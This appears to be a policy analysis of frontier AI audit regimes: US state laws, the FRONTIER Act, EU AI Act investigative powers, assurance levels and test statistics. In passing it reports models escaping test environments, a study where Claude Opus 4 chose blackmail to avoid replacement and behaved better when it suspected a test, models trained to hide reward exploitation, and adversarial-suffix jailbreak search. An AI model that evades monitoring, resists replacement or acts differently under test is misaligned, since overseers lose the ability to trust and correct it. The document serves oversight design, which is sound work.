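- The state laws look back at the previous calendar year. A start-up whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2028 to $2 billion in 2029 would not be large until January 2030. The FRONTIER Act recalculates every month.
- Counting affiliates stops a rich company from putting its model in a small subsidiary. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control. The federal bill mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent company that owns the developer directly. This is probably a drafting slip.

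Where a developer is based matters much less. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, though it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Crowell & Moring concludes that the three state laws cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

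### What the system is for

In 2024, the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations excluded every AI system then in use. Some systems now exceed that threshold, but the institute's other objection, that the risks of AI depend closely on where people use it, still holds. A program that sorts job applications may need very little training compute and still deny thousands of people a fair chance at work.

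The EU classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their use, not on the model's size or the developer's revenue. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include safety components of transport networks, software that scores exams or sorts CVs, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and remote biometric identification.

A list of uses misses dangers that arise before anyone has chosen a use. A general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon without falling under a listed use such as hiring or credit scoring, which is why the EU has separate rules for such models. Coverage also depends heavily on how the developer describes the product. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.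 Software intended only for convenience or better performance no longer counts. A regulator would need to check that customers actually use the product for its stated purpose.

The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules:

- For the listed uses, such as employment and education, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).
- For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, the new date is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

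According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. The EU said it made them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies and procedures for assessing products. Listing many covered uses achieves little without standards to check them against and people to check them.

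### Designation by a regulator

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk when it falls below the 10²⁵ threshold. The criteria include the model's parameter count, data set size, compute, and input and output types (Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*). This is the most direct way to address efficiency gains, because the regulator can respond to individual models. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that it does not belong in the category, and providers can also contest a designation.

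A regulator can designate a model only if it knows about it, and a small developer below the compute threshold has no duty to notify the regulator. Designation also gives officials discretion that companies will contest. I expect designation to work better as a supplement to a compute threshold than as a replacement for one, since the threshold covers the obvious cases automatically and leaves officials free to look for the unusual ones.

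### What sets off an audit

The four US measures require a developer to publish its own report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, but none requires an outside audit before release. Audits before release give the auditor more influence, because the developer is waiting to launch, but they can delay useful products. EU law requires assessment of high-risk systems before sale, and China reviews certain public-facing services before launch.

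Periodic audits are easier to schedule. In Illinois, annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But if an auditor finishes in January and the developer releases a new model in February, the next audit may be eleven months away.

A substantial modification to a model can justify an earlier check, provided the law defines "substantial modification" well. The FRONTIER Act describes it as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. This wording is a poor fit for further training, which can make a model much more capable without changing how customers access it. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write more precise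 criteria. The state laws leave more to developers, which must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. An auditor could then find that a developer had followed its own test but that the test was far too lax.

A company that modifies another firm's model may become responsible for the result. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission treats the company as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the smaller model in the worked example, a third is 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and ordinary fine-tuning by a customer would use far less. If the customer cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

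Under the state laws, loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, as far as is known, so it would probably not have qualified on that ground, though it might have qualified on another if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for loss of control and gives developers 72 hours to report. The Under Secretary could then order an extra assessment, but only of a very large developer. The company with $3 billion in revenue could have a serious incident and not be audited until its next yearly audit.

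Audits triggered by suspicion are the rarest kind in these measures. The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides only for a yearly audit, so an employee's warning would not bring it forward. The FRONTIER Act does better for very large developers, whose assessor must report within seven days if it decides, in light of new information, that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments would cover the remaining cases if it were extended to all large developers, and requiring written reasons would limit orders made without specific grounds.

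### Models still inside the company

The US measures apply before a model is released, which matters because the 2026 break-ins happened during testing. They define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would also bar a large developer from even developing such a model without a current disclosure statement on file with the government.

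All four measures also cover internal use to some extent. Large developers must send the government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In Illinois, the yearly auditor must check compliance with this duty and with the rule that safety frameworks must address internal risks. The FRONTIER Act expressly extends the assessments of very large developers to models they use themselves.

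The public would still learn little about a model used only inside the company that developed it. Developers must publish a report on a model only when they deploy it, and giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. This matters more as developers use AI to build AI, because the models doing that work might have no outside customers. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, warns that California will have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

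The EU's AI Act is less clear about models that have not yet been released. It applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and its definition of such a model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their release. Another clause exempts pre-release research, testing and development, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that these exemptions cover the tests that led to the 2026 break-ins, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

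On a literal reading they have a good case, especially for a research model that the company never sells. But other parts of the regime make little sense if the law doesn't cover a model until launch. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the 10²⁵ threshold or the provider expects it to. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also describes a duty to notify it when "developing" a model with systemic risk. The exemption is weaker still for new versions of a model already on sale, because the Commission's guidelines cover a model's whole lifecycle.

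The Commission might also be able to rely on the exception for real-world conditions, since the models under test reached real companies' computers. A developer would reply that it had planned a simulation and that the escape was an accident. The Commission's guidelines cannot settle the dispute, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A legislature writing a new audit law can avoid this dispute by making the duty apply from the start of training and stating that it covers tests and internal use.

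## The standard an auditor measures against

A developer can pass a compliance audit and fail an adequacy assessment on the same facts. Suppose its safety framework requires two managers to review the release of any new model that solves more than 90% of a set of hacking exercises. A model solves 85%, and the developer releases it with no special safeguards. A compliance auditor checks the score, confirms that the rule did not apply, and reports that the developer followed its framework. An assessor of adequacy asks why the threshold is 90%, whether a model that solves 85% could already help criminals break into a hospital's network, and how a review by two managers would reduce that risk.

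A more careful firm, by contrast, might promise five outside reviews before every release and carry out four. It would have departed from its framework, though its models may well be safer. A law that requires only compliance audits therefore gives developers a reason to make modest, vaguely worded promises. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI itself called its framework's wording "ambiguous", so an auditor would have had to decide what OpenAI had promised before checking whether it had complied.

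### How the US measures define the standard

US legislators have mostly started from the developers' own safety frameworks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes these frameworks as processes that define when a system's capabilities reach a high-risk threshold, which triggers risk assessments and safeguards. Scott Singer and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's SB 53 relies on the frameworks because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Politics also played a part. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

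Illinois' SB 315 is near the compliance end of the scale. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how well the safeguards should work. The developer with the 90% rule could comply, since its framework has a threshold and describes what happens above it.

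The Illinois auditor checks more than the framework. The audit clause covers every requirement in the same section of the act, including the public reports on new models and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so the audit need not cover it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the yearly audit covers only compliance with the developer's framework. But the bill also requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. If those minimums were specific enough, for example by requiring certain safeguards for any model that can carry out a network attack unaided, the 90% rule would be unlawful. If they only repeated the bill's list of topics, the result would be close to the Illinois law. Either way, the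 bill does not require the yearly auditor to compare the framework with the federal minimums. The government would have to do that itself, although the auditor will already have read the framework closely and could make the comparison at little extra cost.

Both measures also let a developer loosen its framework during the year if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The auditor would then measure the developer against the looser version.

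The FRONTIER Act's assessments by independent verification organizations (IVOs) are at the adequacy end. They apply only to very large developers and cover the firm's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, compares the two kinds of check to grading an essay, where a professor can see at a glance that a student has answered the question but has to work to judge whether the argument is sound.

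The comparison suits the adequacy assessment, but it makes checking compliance sound too easy. An auditor needs logs, interviews and some repeated tests to establish whether staff applied a safeguard to every version of a model or ran a test as described.

### The FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk

An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The Office of Rep. Trahan calls this definition the benchmark for IVO assessments. The natural way to write it down is as a comparison of expected values:

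sum of (probability × size) over benefits > sum of (probability × size) over catastrophes

Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion a year and, with its current safeguards, a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. Its expected harm is $10 billion a year, so it passes. It would still pass with any annual chance of catastrophe below 5%.

Suppose that another safeguard, costing $100 million a year, would reduce the chance from 1% to 0.1%. It would prevent $9 billion in expected harm, ninety times its cost. The FRONTIER test does not require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. British workplace safety law, by contrast, makes employers reduce risks so far as is "reasonably practicable", which would usually require a safeguard this cheap. The FRONTIER test also allows more risk as a model becomes more useful. If the benefits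 doubled to $100 billion, the permitted chance of catastrophe would double to 10%.

The bill counts any anticipated benefit in the comparison, but the only risk it counts is that of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Under this definition, a model that made thousands of small frauds easier might have no catastrophic risk.

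To reach a verdict by this method, an IVO would have to estimate at least these quantities:

- how often people will try to misuse the model for an attack on this scale, and how likely the model is to cause one without being asked;
- how much help it gives beyond public sources, since the bill excludes information that is available elsewhere in a similar form;
- how often the safeguards would stop an attack by someone determined to get around them;
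- how many people would be hurt and what the damage would cost, with some rate of exchange between lives and dollars;
- how large the benefits are, over what period, and compared with what. If a rival's model can do nearly the same work, most of the benefits would arrive without this one.

Some of these are ordinary, such as the dollar value US agencies put on avoided deaths when they weigh the costs of a new safety rule. The probability of catastrophe is much harder to estimate, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. In the example, two experts who put it at 1% and 10% would reach opposite verdicts, and no available test would show which was right.

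### Whether anyone can audit it

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects to who does the weighing. Its president, Brad Carson, says in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill lets AI companies decide by their own cost-benefit analysis whether to deploy a high-risk model, although they have a strong incentive to release it. This is right about the release decision, since the bill requires no approval before launch and an IVO's report may come months afterwards. It is less fair to the assessment, which the bill gives to the IVO. For developers below the "very large" tier, though, the bill never requires an outsider to do the weighing.

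The bill's defenders answer that Congress should set the goal and leave the methods open. King argues that technical criteria suited to today's models would soon be out of date, and that the model itself may stop being the right thing to regulate as customers adapt it. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO approach, says the bill sets "one public standard" and lets licensed organisations compete on how to test for it. Organisations whose work proves inadequate would lose their licences.

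The licence threat is weaker than it sounds, because catastrophes are rare. If an IVO approves a developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing one, there is still a 90% chance that nothing has happened after ten years (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). In that case, the IVO's record looks the same as that of a much stricter competitor. Developers would meanwhile choose between IVOs based on what they can observe. King expects them to avoid IVOs with a reputation for incompetence, but also those that are slow or charge more. The polluting factories in Gujarat had similar preferences.

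Fathom's "one public standard" is also less definite than the phrase suggests. In June 2026, before the FRONTIER Act was introduced, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by a member of Fathom, compared independent verification to a crash test. The federal testing centre CAISI and other experts would set the acceptable risk. A crash test fixes the speed, the barrier and the result a car must achieve. Governments can set similar tests for AI. China's pre-release review has numerical pass marks, and US officials have a set of classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities. The FRONTIER Act's formula has no numbers, and each IVO would propose its own benchmarks for applying it.

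ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would have government officials fill this gap. They would set binding adequacy standards on a fixed cycle, which deals with King's worry about rules going out of date, and would do most of the checking themselves. Officials would lack the same evidence that an IVO lacks, but they would choose a level of risk on behalf of the public, and it would be the same for every developer.

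The FRONTIER Act allows a compromise. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to specify the comparison for benefits, the period, and the attacks that every IVO must consider. The rules could also require a range of estimates instead of a single figure. In the example, the model passes at 1% but fails at 10%, so an honest IVO would report that a tenfold error in the estimate could change its verdict. An auditor can check this reasoning even when nobody knows the true probability.

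### The European route

EU law sets requirements that apply whatever a company has promised. For high-risk systems, as Verma and colleagues describe, the AI Act requires risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logs and adequate information for users. It also requires that the risks remaining after safeguards be "acceptable" and that accuracy be "appropriate". The standard therefore covers adequacy, but in terms that a laboratory cannot test. For example, the Act doesn't specify how many good applicants a CV-sorting program may wrongly reject.

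Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write technical specifications for the legal requirements. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is optional, but a provider that uses its own method has to show the method is good enough.

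The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the standards were still late in July 2026, when the EU postponed the high-risk requirements. If the delay continues, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity.

Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of AI systems for hiring, education and public services can assess their own systems, although Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies as evaluating them before deployment. The Article reserves certification by these outside bodies mainly for biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need it under other EU laws. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and issues a certificate if they meet the Act's requirements.

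Even a biometric provider may assess itself if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Where no standards exist, it must go to a notified body. Late standards therefore create more work for notified bodies, and member states have been slow to set up the procedures for designating those bodies. Because of the postponement, providers of the listed biometric systems do not need certificates from notified bodies until December 2027.

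General-purpose models follow a separate process that does not involve notified bodies. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable ones have had a legal duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how they can meet this duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Until a harmonised standard exists, signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other providers must do so in some other way.

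A signatory to the code's safety chapter writes a framework, defines its own tiers of risk and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This resembles the American approach, except that the provider also has a legal duty to mitigate systemic risk. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, could agree that a provider had fully followed its framework and still find that it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

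Whether it will do so is uncertain. The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules only since August 2026. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the code and will give them "increased trust". If officials check only adherence, a standard that includes adequacy could become a compliance check in practice.

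### How much confidence an audit can support

An auditor who spends a year reading a company's internal records can deserve much more trust than one who spends three weeks testing a model through its public interface, even if both apply the same standard. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would let readers tell such audits apart. The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

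| Level | Typical work | A conclusion it could support | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of black-box tests, some documents and interviews | The auditor found no evidence that this system can reliably assist new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box tests, log samples and interviews across the firm | The company's own tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
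| AAL-3, high | Several years of white-box access and continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs, with surprise inspections | The company is obeying agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

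Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027. METR's eight-week investigation at Anthropic went beyond black-box testing but was much shorter and narrower than a full AAL-2 audit.

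The yearly audits in the US measures have to establish whether a company did what its framework says. An AAL-1 audit cannot reliably detect a gap between documents and practice, so these audits need at least AAL-2. Yet neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act specifies a level of assurance. Under both, auditors must follow generally accepted auditing practices, but few exist for frontier AI. An auditor could do AAL-1 work and report "substantial" compliance, and the public would have no easy way to tell how reliable the finding is.

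An IVO's task is even harder, because a verdict on a whole company's catastrophic risk depends on models and training runs that the company may not have disclosed. Only the two highest assurance levels are meant to find those. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to describe any limits on its access and on its ability to assess the developer thoroughly. These limits would be much easier to compare if the IVO also had to state the assurance level.

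### What 300 clean trials prove

Auditors often have to draw conclusions from tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose an auditor makes 300 independent attempts to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and the model refuses every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

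The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. With no failures in a large number of trials n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

A bound of 1% is weak for a product with many users. If people made a million similar requests, it would allow up to 10,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million trials with no failures.

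Anthropic's review of its own hacking tests shows how rare a serious failure can be. The review initially found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000 if each break-in counts as one transcript. An auditor who ran 300 trials under the same conditions would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing a break-in. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 141,000 trials without a break-in.

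The calculation also assumes that the auditor sees every trial. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A developer that ran 20 such batches would have a 63% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and could show the auditor only that one. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect this kind of cherry-picking at AAL-2 but not at AAL-1.

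### When the bound does not apply

The 3/n rule describes the failure rate only for the kind of prompt and set-up the auditor tested. Three hundred rewordings of ten attacks are closer to ten trials than to 300. Real attackers also search until they find a prompt that works, rather than choosing prompts at random, and then reuse it. A weakness that affects one prompt in 10,000 can therefore still let them succeed almost every time.

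The deployed system may also differ from the one tested. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, for example by adding a tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a single chat may still complete it in pieces when software links many steps together.

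The 2026 incidents are a clear example of tests that did not resemble real conditions, because none of Anthropic's pre-release exercises had reproduced the circumstances that led to the incidents. Running the same exercises more times would have tightened the bound for those exercises but revealed little about what the models did when they reached real companies' systems.

A harder problem arises if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as the more likely test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

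Recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. They asked it to consider whether the situation was a test. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that the situation was a test.

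The scenario was designed to provoke blackmail, so neither figure estimates how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The experiment also does not prove that suspicion of a test caused the better behaviour, because the researchers sorted the runs by the model's own statements. But the gap is large enough that an auditor cannot assume the model fails as often in use as it does under test. Running more trials does not solve this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate under test.

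Auditors can narrow the gap by building trials from records of real use, keeping the trials secret from the developer, and confirming that they are testing the same model customers get. With grey-box or white-box access, they can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, and check whether its behaviour changes when they suppress those signs. Black-box access allows neither, and the developer holds the records of real use.

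## Powers to obtain documents, test models and enter premises

Developers hold most of the evidence that an audit needs, including test results, logs of real use and the model itself, and they employ the staff who know what went wrong. To obtain this evidence, regulators may be able to ask for documents, demand explanations, test the model, examine its code and weights, interview staff or enter the premises. Each power can reveal failures that milder ones would not, but using it usually takes more of the developer's time or exposes more of its confidential information.

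A developer might tell a regulator that the models it is testing cannot reach the internet. The EU has asked developers about claims like this since the Hugging Face breach.

### Documents and explanations

The regulator can first request the design of the test environment, the records of any checks on it and the incident reports. These may show that nobody ever tested the barrier, or that a check found a hole and nobody recorded a repair. Documents are useful for finding missing work and contradictions, and a regulator can request them from many companies at once. But a network diagram shows what the engineers meant to build, and the network may have changed since.

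A regulator with the power to demand explanations can make a developer explain what its own documents mean. For example, if the regulator asks what "no internet access" means, the developer might answer that models can't open web pages but can download software through a company server that is itself online. The claim could be misleading even if every document were accurate. The regulator can also ask how many times the developer ran a test before it got the result it reported, a detail that would not appear in a polished report.

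A written answer also commits the company to what it said. If later evidence contradicts it, the regulator may be able to punish the company for the false answer without first proving that the environment was unsafe.

### Testing the model from outside

With black-box access, an auditor could give the model a series of hacking exercises and record whether it attacks anything outside the permitted targets. This can reveal a failure that the developer does not know about, even when the developer has sincerely written that its model respects limits.

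If a model refuses to help with an attack during a test, the auditor can't tell from the refusal alone whether the model lacks the skill, has the skill but has learned to refuse, or was blocked by a separate filter. The difference matters if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief won't run the filter and can train the model to stop refusing.

Searching for weaknesses from outside is also slow. Some attacks add a string of odd-looking text to a request to make the model comply. If the string has 20 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 50,000, the number of possible strings is

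50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

An auditor can start with one string and improve it one token at a time, but with a 20-token string and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each step offers a million possible changes. Without access to the model's internals, the auditor has to try them or guess which will work.

### Weights, source code and training data

An auditor who can compute with a model's weights can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the model's answer. One such calculation can roughly rank a million possible changes, so the auditor can try the few hundred most promising. This is one reason Casper and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on black-box access, argue that white-box attacks make for stronger audits. Skilled testers still find many weaknesses without the weights, and those findings are just as valid, so access to the weights matters most when an auditor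 finds nothing and has to judge whether the search was thorough enough.

The auditor can also fine-tune the model briefly on examples of compliance. If the model then carries out attacks it used to refuse, and the examples were too few to teach it how, it probably already had the skill.

Source code can reveal failures that the model's weights don't. The code and configuration files around a model determine which filters run, which customers are exempt from them and what the company logs. In the example, they would list the machines that the test environment can contact. An auditor with only the weights could miss that the model had a route to the internet.

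Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared levels of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

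The experiment had only four teams, and the fourth lacked both the training data and the model weights, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered more. Because the successful teams relied heavily on the training data, the experiment is better evidence for giving auditors the data than for giving them the weights alone.

The main objection to white-box access is that it could help someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can work with the model's weights without taking a copy, either through an interface that runs only approved operations or in a secure room at the developer's site. These arrangements reduce the risk considerably, but they leave the developer in control of the machines that run the audit.

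### Interviews and entry

OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Logs might show when the signs appeared, and the configuration might show the security gap. Neither would necessarily show who noticed the signs, whom they told or why testing continued, because people often settle such matters in conversation. An investigator who interviews an engineer and a manager separately can compare their accounts, which is impossible with a written answer that the company's lawyers have edited. But staff forget things, and many will be reluctant to criticise their employer.

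Inspectors who enter a developer's premises can find things the developer has not disclosed. A regulator can request access only to models that it knows about, and it usually learns of them from the developer. An unannounced visit might turn up a second group of servers running a model that appears in no document. Inspectors can also check physical security for themselves, such as whether the server room door is propped open, instead of relying on the company's written description of its locks.

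Inspectors will probably learn less from visiting an AI developer than from visiting a chemical plant. Much of the evidence is on rented servers in another city or country, and inspectors can learn very little from looking at the machines themselves. The power to enter is therefore much more useful if officials can also require staff to log in, retrieve records and explain what is on the screen.

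### Article 91: the EU's power to ask

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission two main powers to investigate general-purpose models, and both became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Before then, developers chose whether to give access. Anthropic, for instance, offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The AI Office had also spent a year talking with developers about compliance.

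*Article 91*, as consolidated on the European Commission's website, lets the Commission request the technical documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline. It must also list the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for their answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends a request.

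Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because the Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about models. The wording is broad enough to cover documents and written explanations, but it does not mention interviews. Officials may ask the company who knew about a flaw in its test environment, but the company chooses who drafts the reply.

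### Article 92: the EU's power to test

The Commission can also evaluate the model itself on two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The first is to assess compliance, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts. This second ground does not require the Commission to use Article 91 first, so in an urgent case it could evaluate the model without doing so. On either ground, the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

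Article 92 allows access through programming interfaces (APIs) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which supplies the detailed procedure, does. Under the regulation, the Commission must first adopt a decision that specifies the access it wants, the conditions and the deadline. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and may include:

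- an API, the usual route for black-box tests;
- internal access and source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs.

The list is open-ended, and officials may ask for everything the provider's own employees can use. This goes well beyond the access outside testers usually negotiate. For example, the power to change the system's state might let an evaluator suppress a model's recognition that it is under test. Access to the hosting infrastructure could show which machines a model under test can reach. The list omits training data, which was very important in the experiment by Marks and colleagues, but its open wording and the Commission's power to request any necessary information should cover it.

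A provider might argue that the regulation goes beyond the Act, because an implementing rule cannot create powers that the Act does not grant. That argument looks hard to make about access to model weights, since "further appropriate technical means" is broad and the Act already lists source code as an example.

The regulation also requires providers to ensure that technical restrictions do not materially impede an evaluation, which should rule out limits such as a cap of 100 queries a day. The Commission may make a provider switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, because the provider could otherwise read the questions and train the model to handle them before the next evaluation.

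Switching off logs removes one way for the developer to find out whether an expert has copied the weights. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, asked for better protection of models' integrity and security, and for stronger rights of defence, in its *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026). The final rules permit the Commission to disable logs only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require, and they oblige outside experts to keep information secure. A log that an independent third party holds under seal would protect both sides better, and nothing in the regulation prevents the Commission from arranging one.

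### Who does the testing for the Commission

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can pick them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. The developer does not choose them, which avoids the main fault of Gujarat's old audit system.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management or staff shared with a provider, and any contracts between the two over at least the previous 12 months, but it does not have to reject an expert who has had such contracts. A ban would disqualify many of the best testers, since few organisations can test frontier models and most of those have worked for a developer. Providers may object to an expert in writing, and the Commission may end the appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's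 independence.

### Can the Commission enter a developer's premises?

The European Commission cannot enter a provider's premises under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Articles 91 and 92 contain no power of entry, and neither does the implementing regulation. Access to the "infrastructure used for hosting" a model is technical access for an evaluation, and would be a very weak basis for searching the building.

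Different rules apply to AI systems, which are the products that people use, such as chatbots. If a system's provider had also developed the underlying model, the original *EU AI Act* gave the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority, the type of national regulator that checks products on sale. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 made the Office the only supervisor of such systems and gave it the power to conduct on-site inspections, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The new rules exclude AI in products that other EU laws regulate, certain other high-risk systems, and systems for law enforcement, border control, finance and the courts.

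An earlier draft by the member states would have given inspectors access to "premises, documents, employees and data". Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared these powers to those in competition law. Competition inspectors can arrive without warning, copy records and seal offices.

So the Commission appears able to inspect OpenAI's premises over ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, but not over whether those models comply with the rules on systemic risk. The 2026 break-ins came from test environments, which are not obviously part of any product on sale, so the inspection power probably does not cover the kind of incident that has worried the Commission most.

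### What other EU inspectors can do

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission much fuller powers over the largest platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter premises, examine and copy records, and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. They can demand explanations of the company's algorithms and IT systems, question staff on site, and bring outside auditors and experts. Outside inspections, they can interview anyone who consents.

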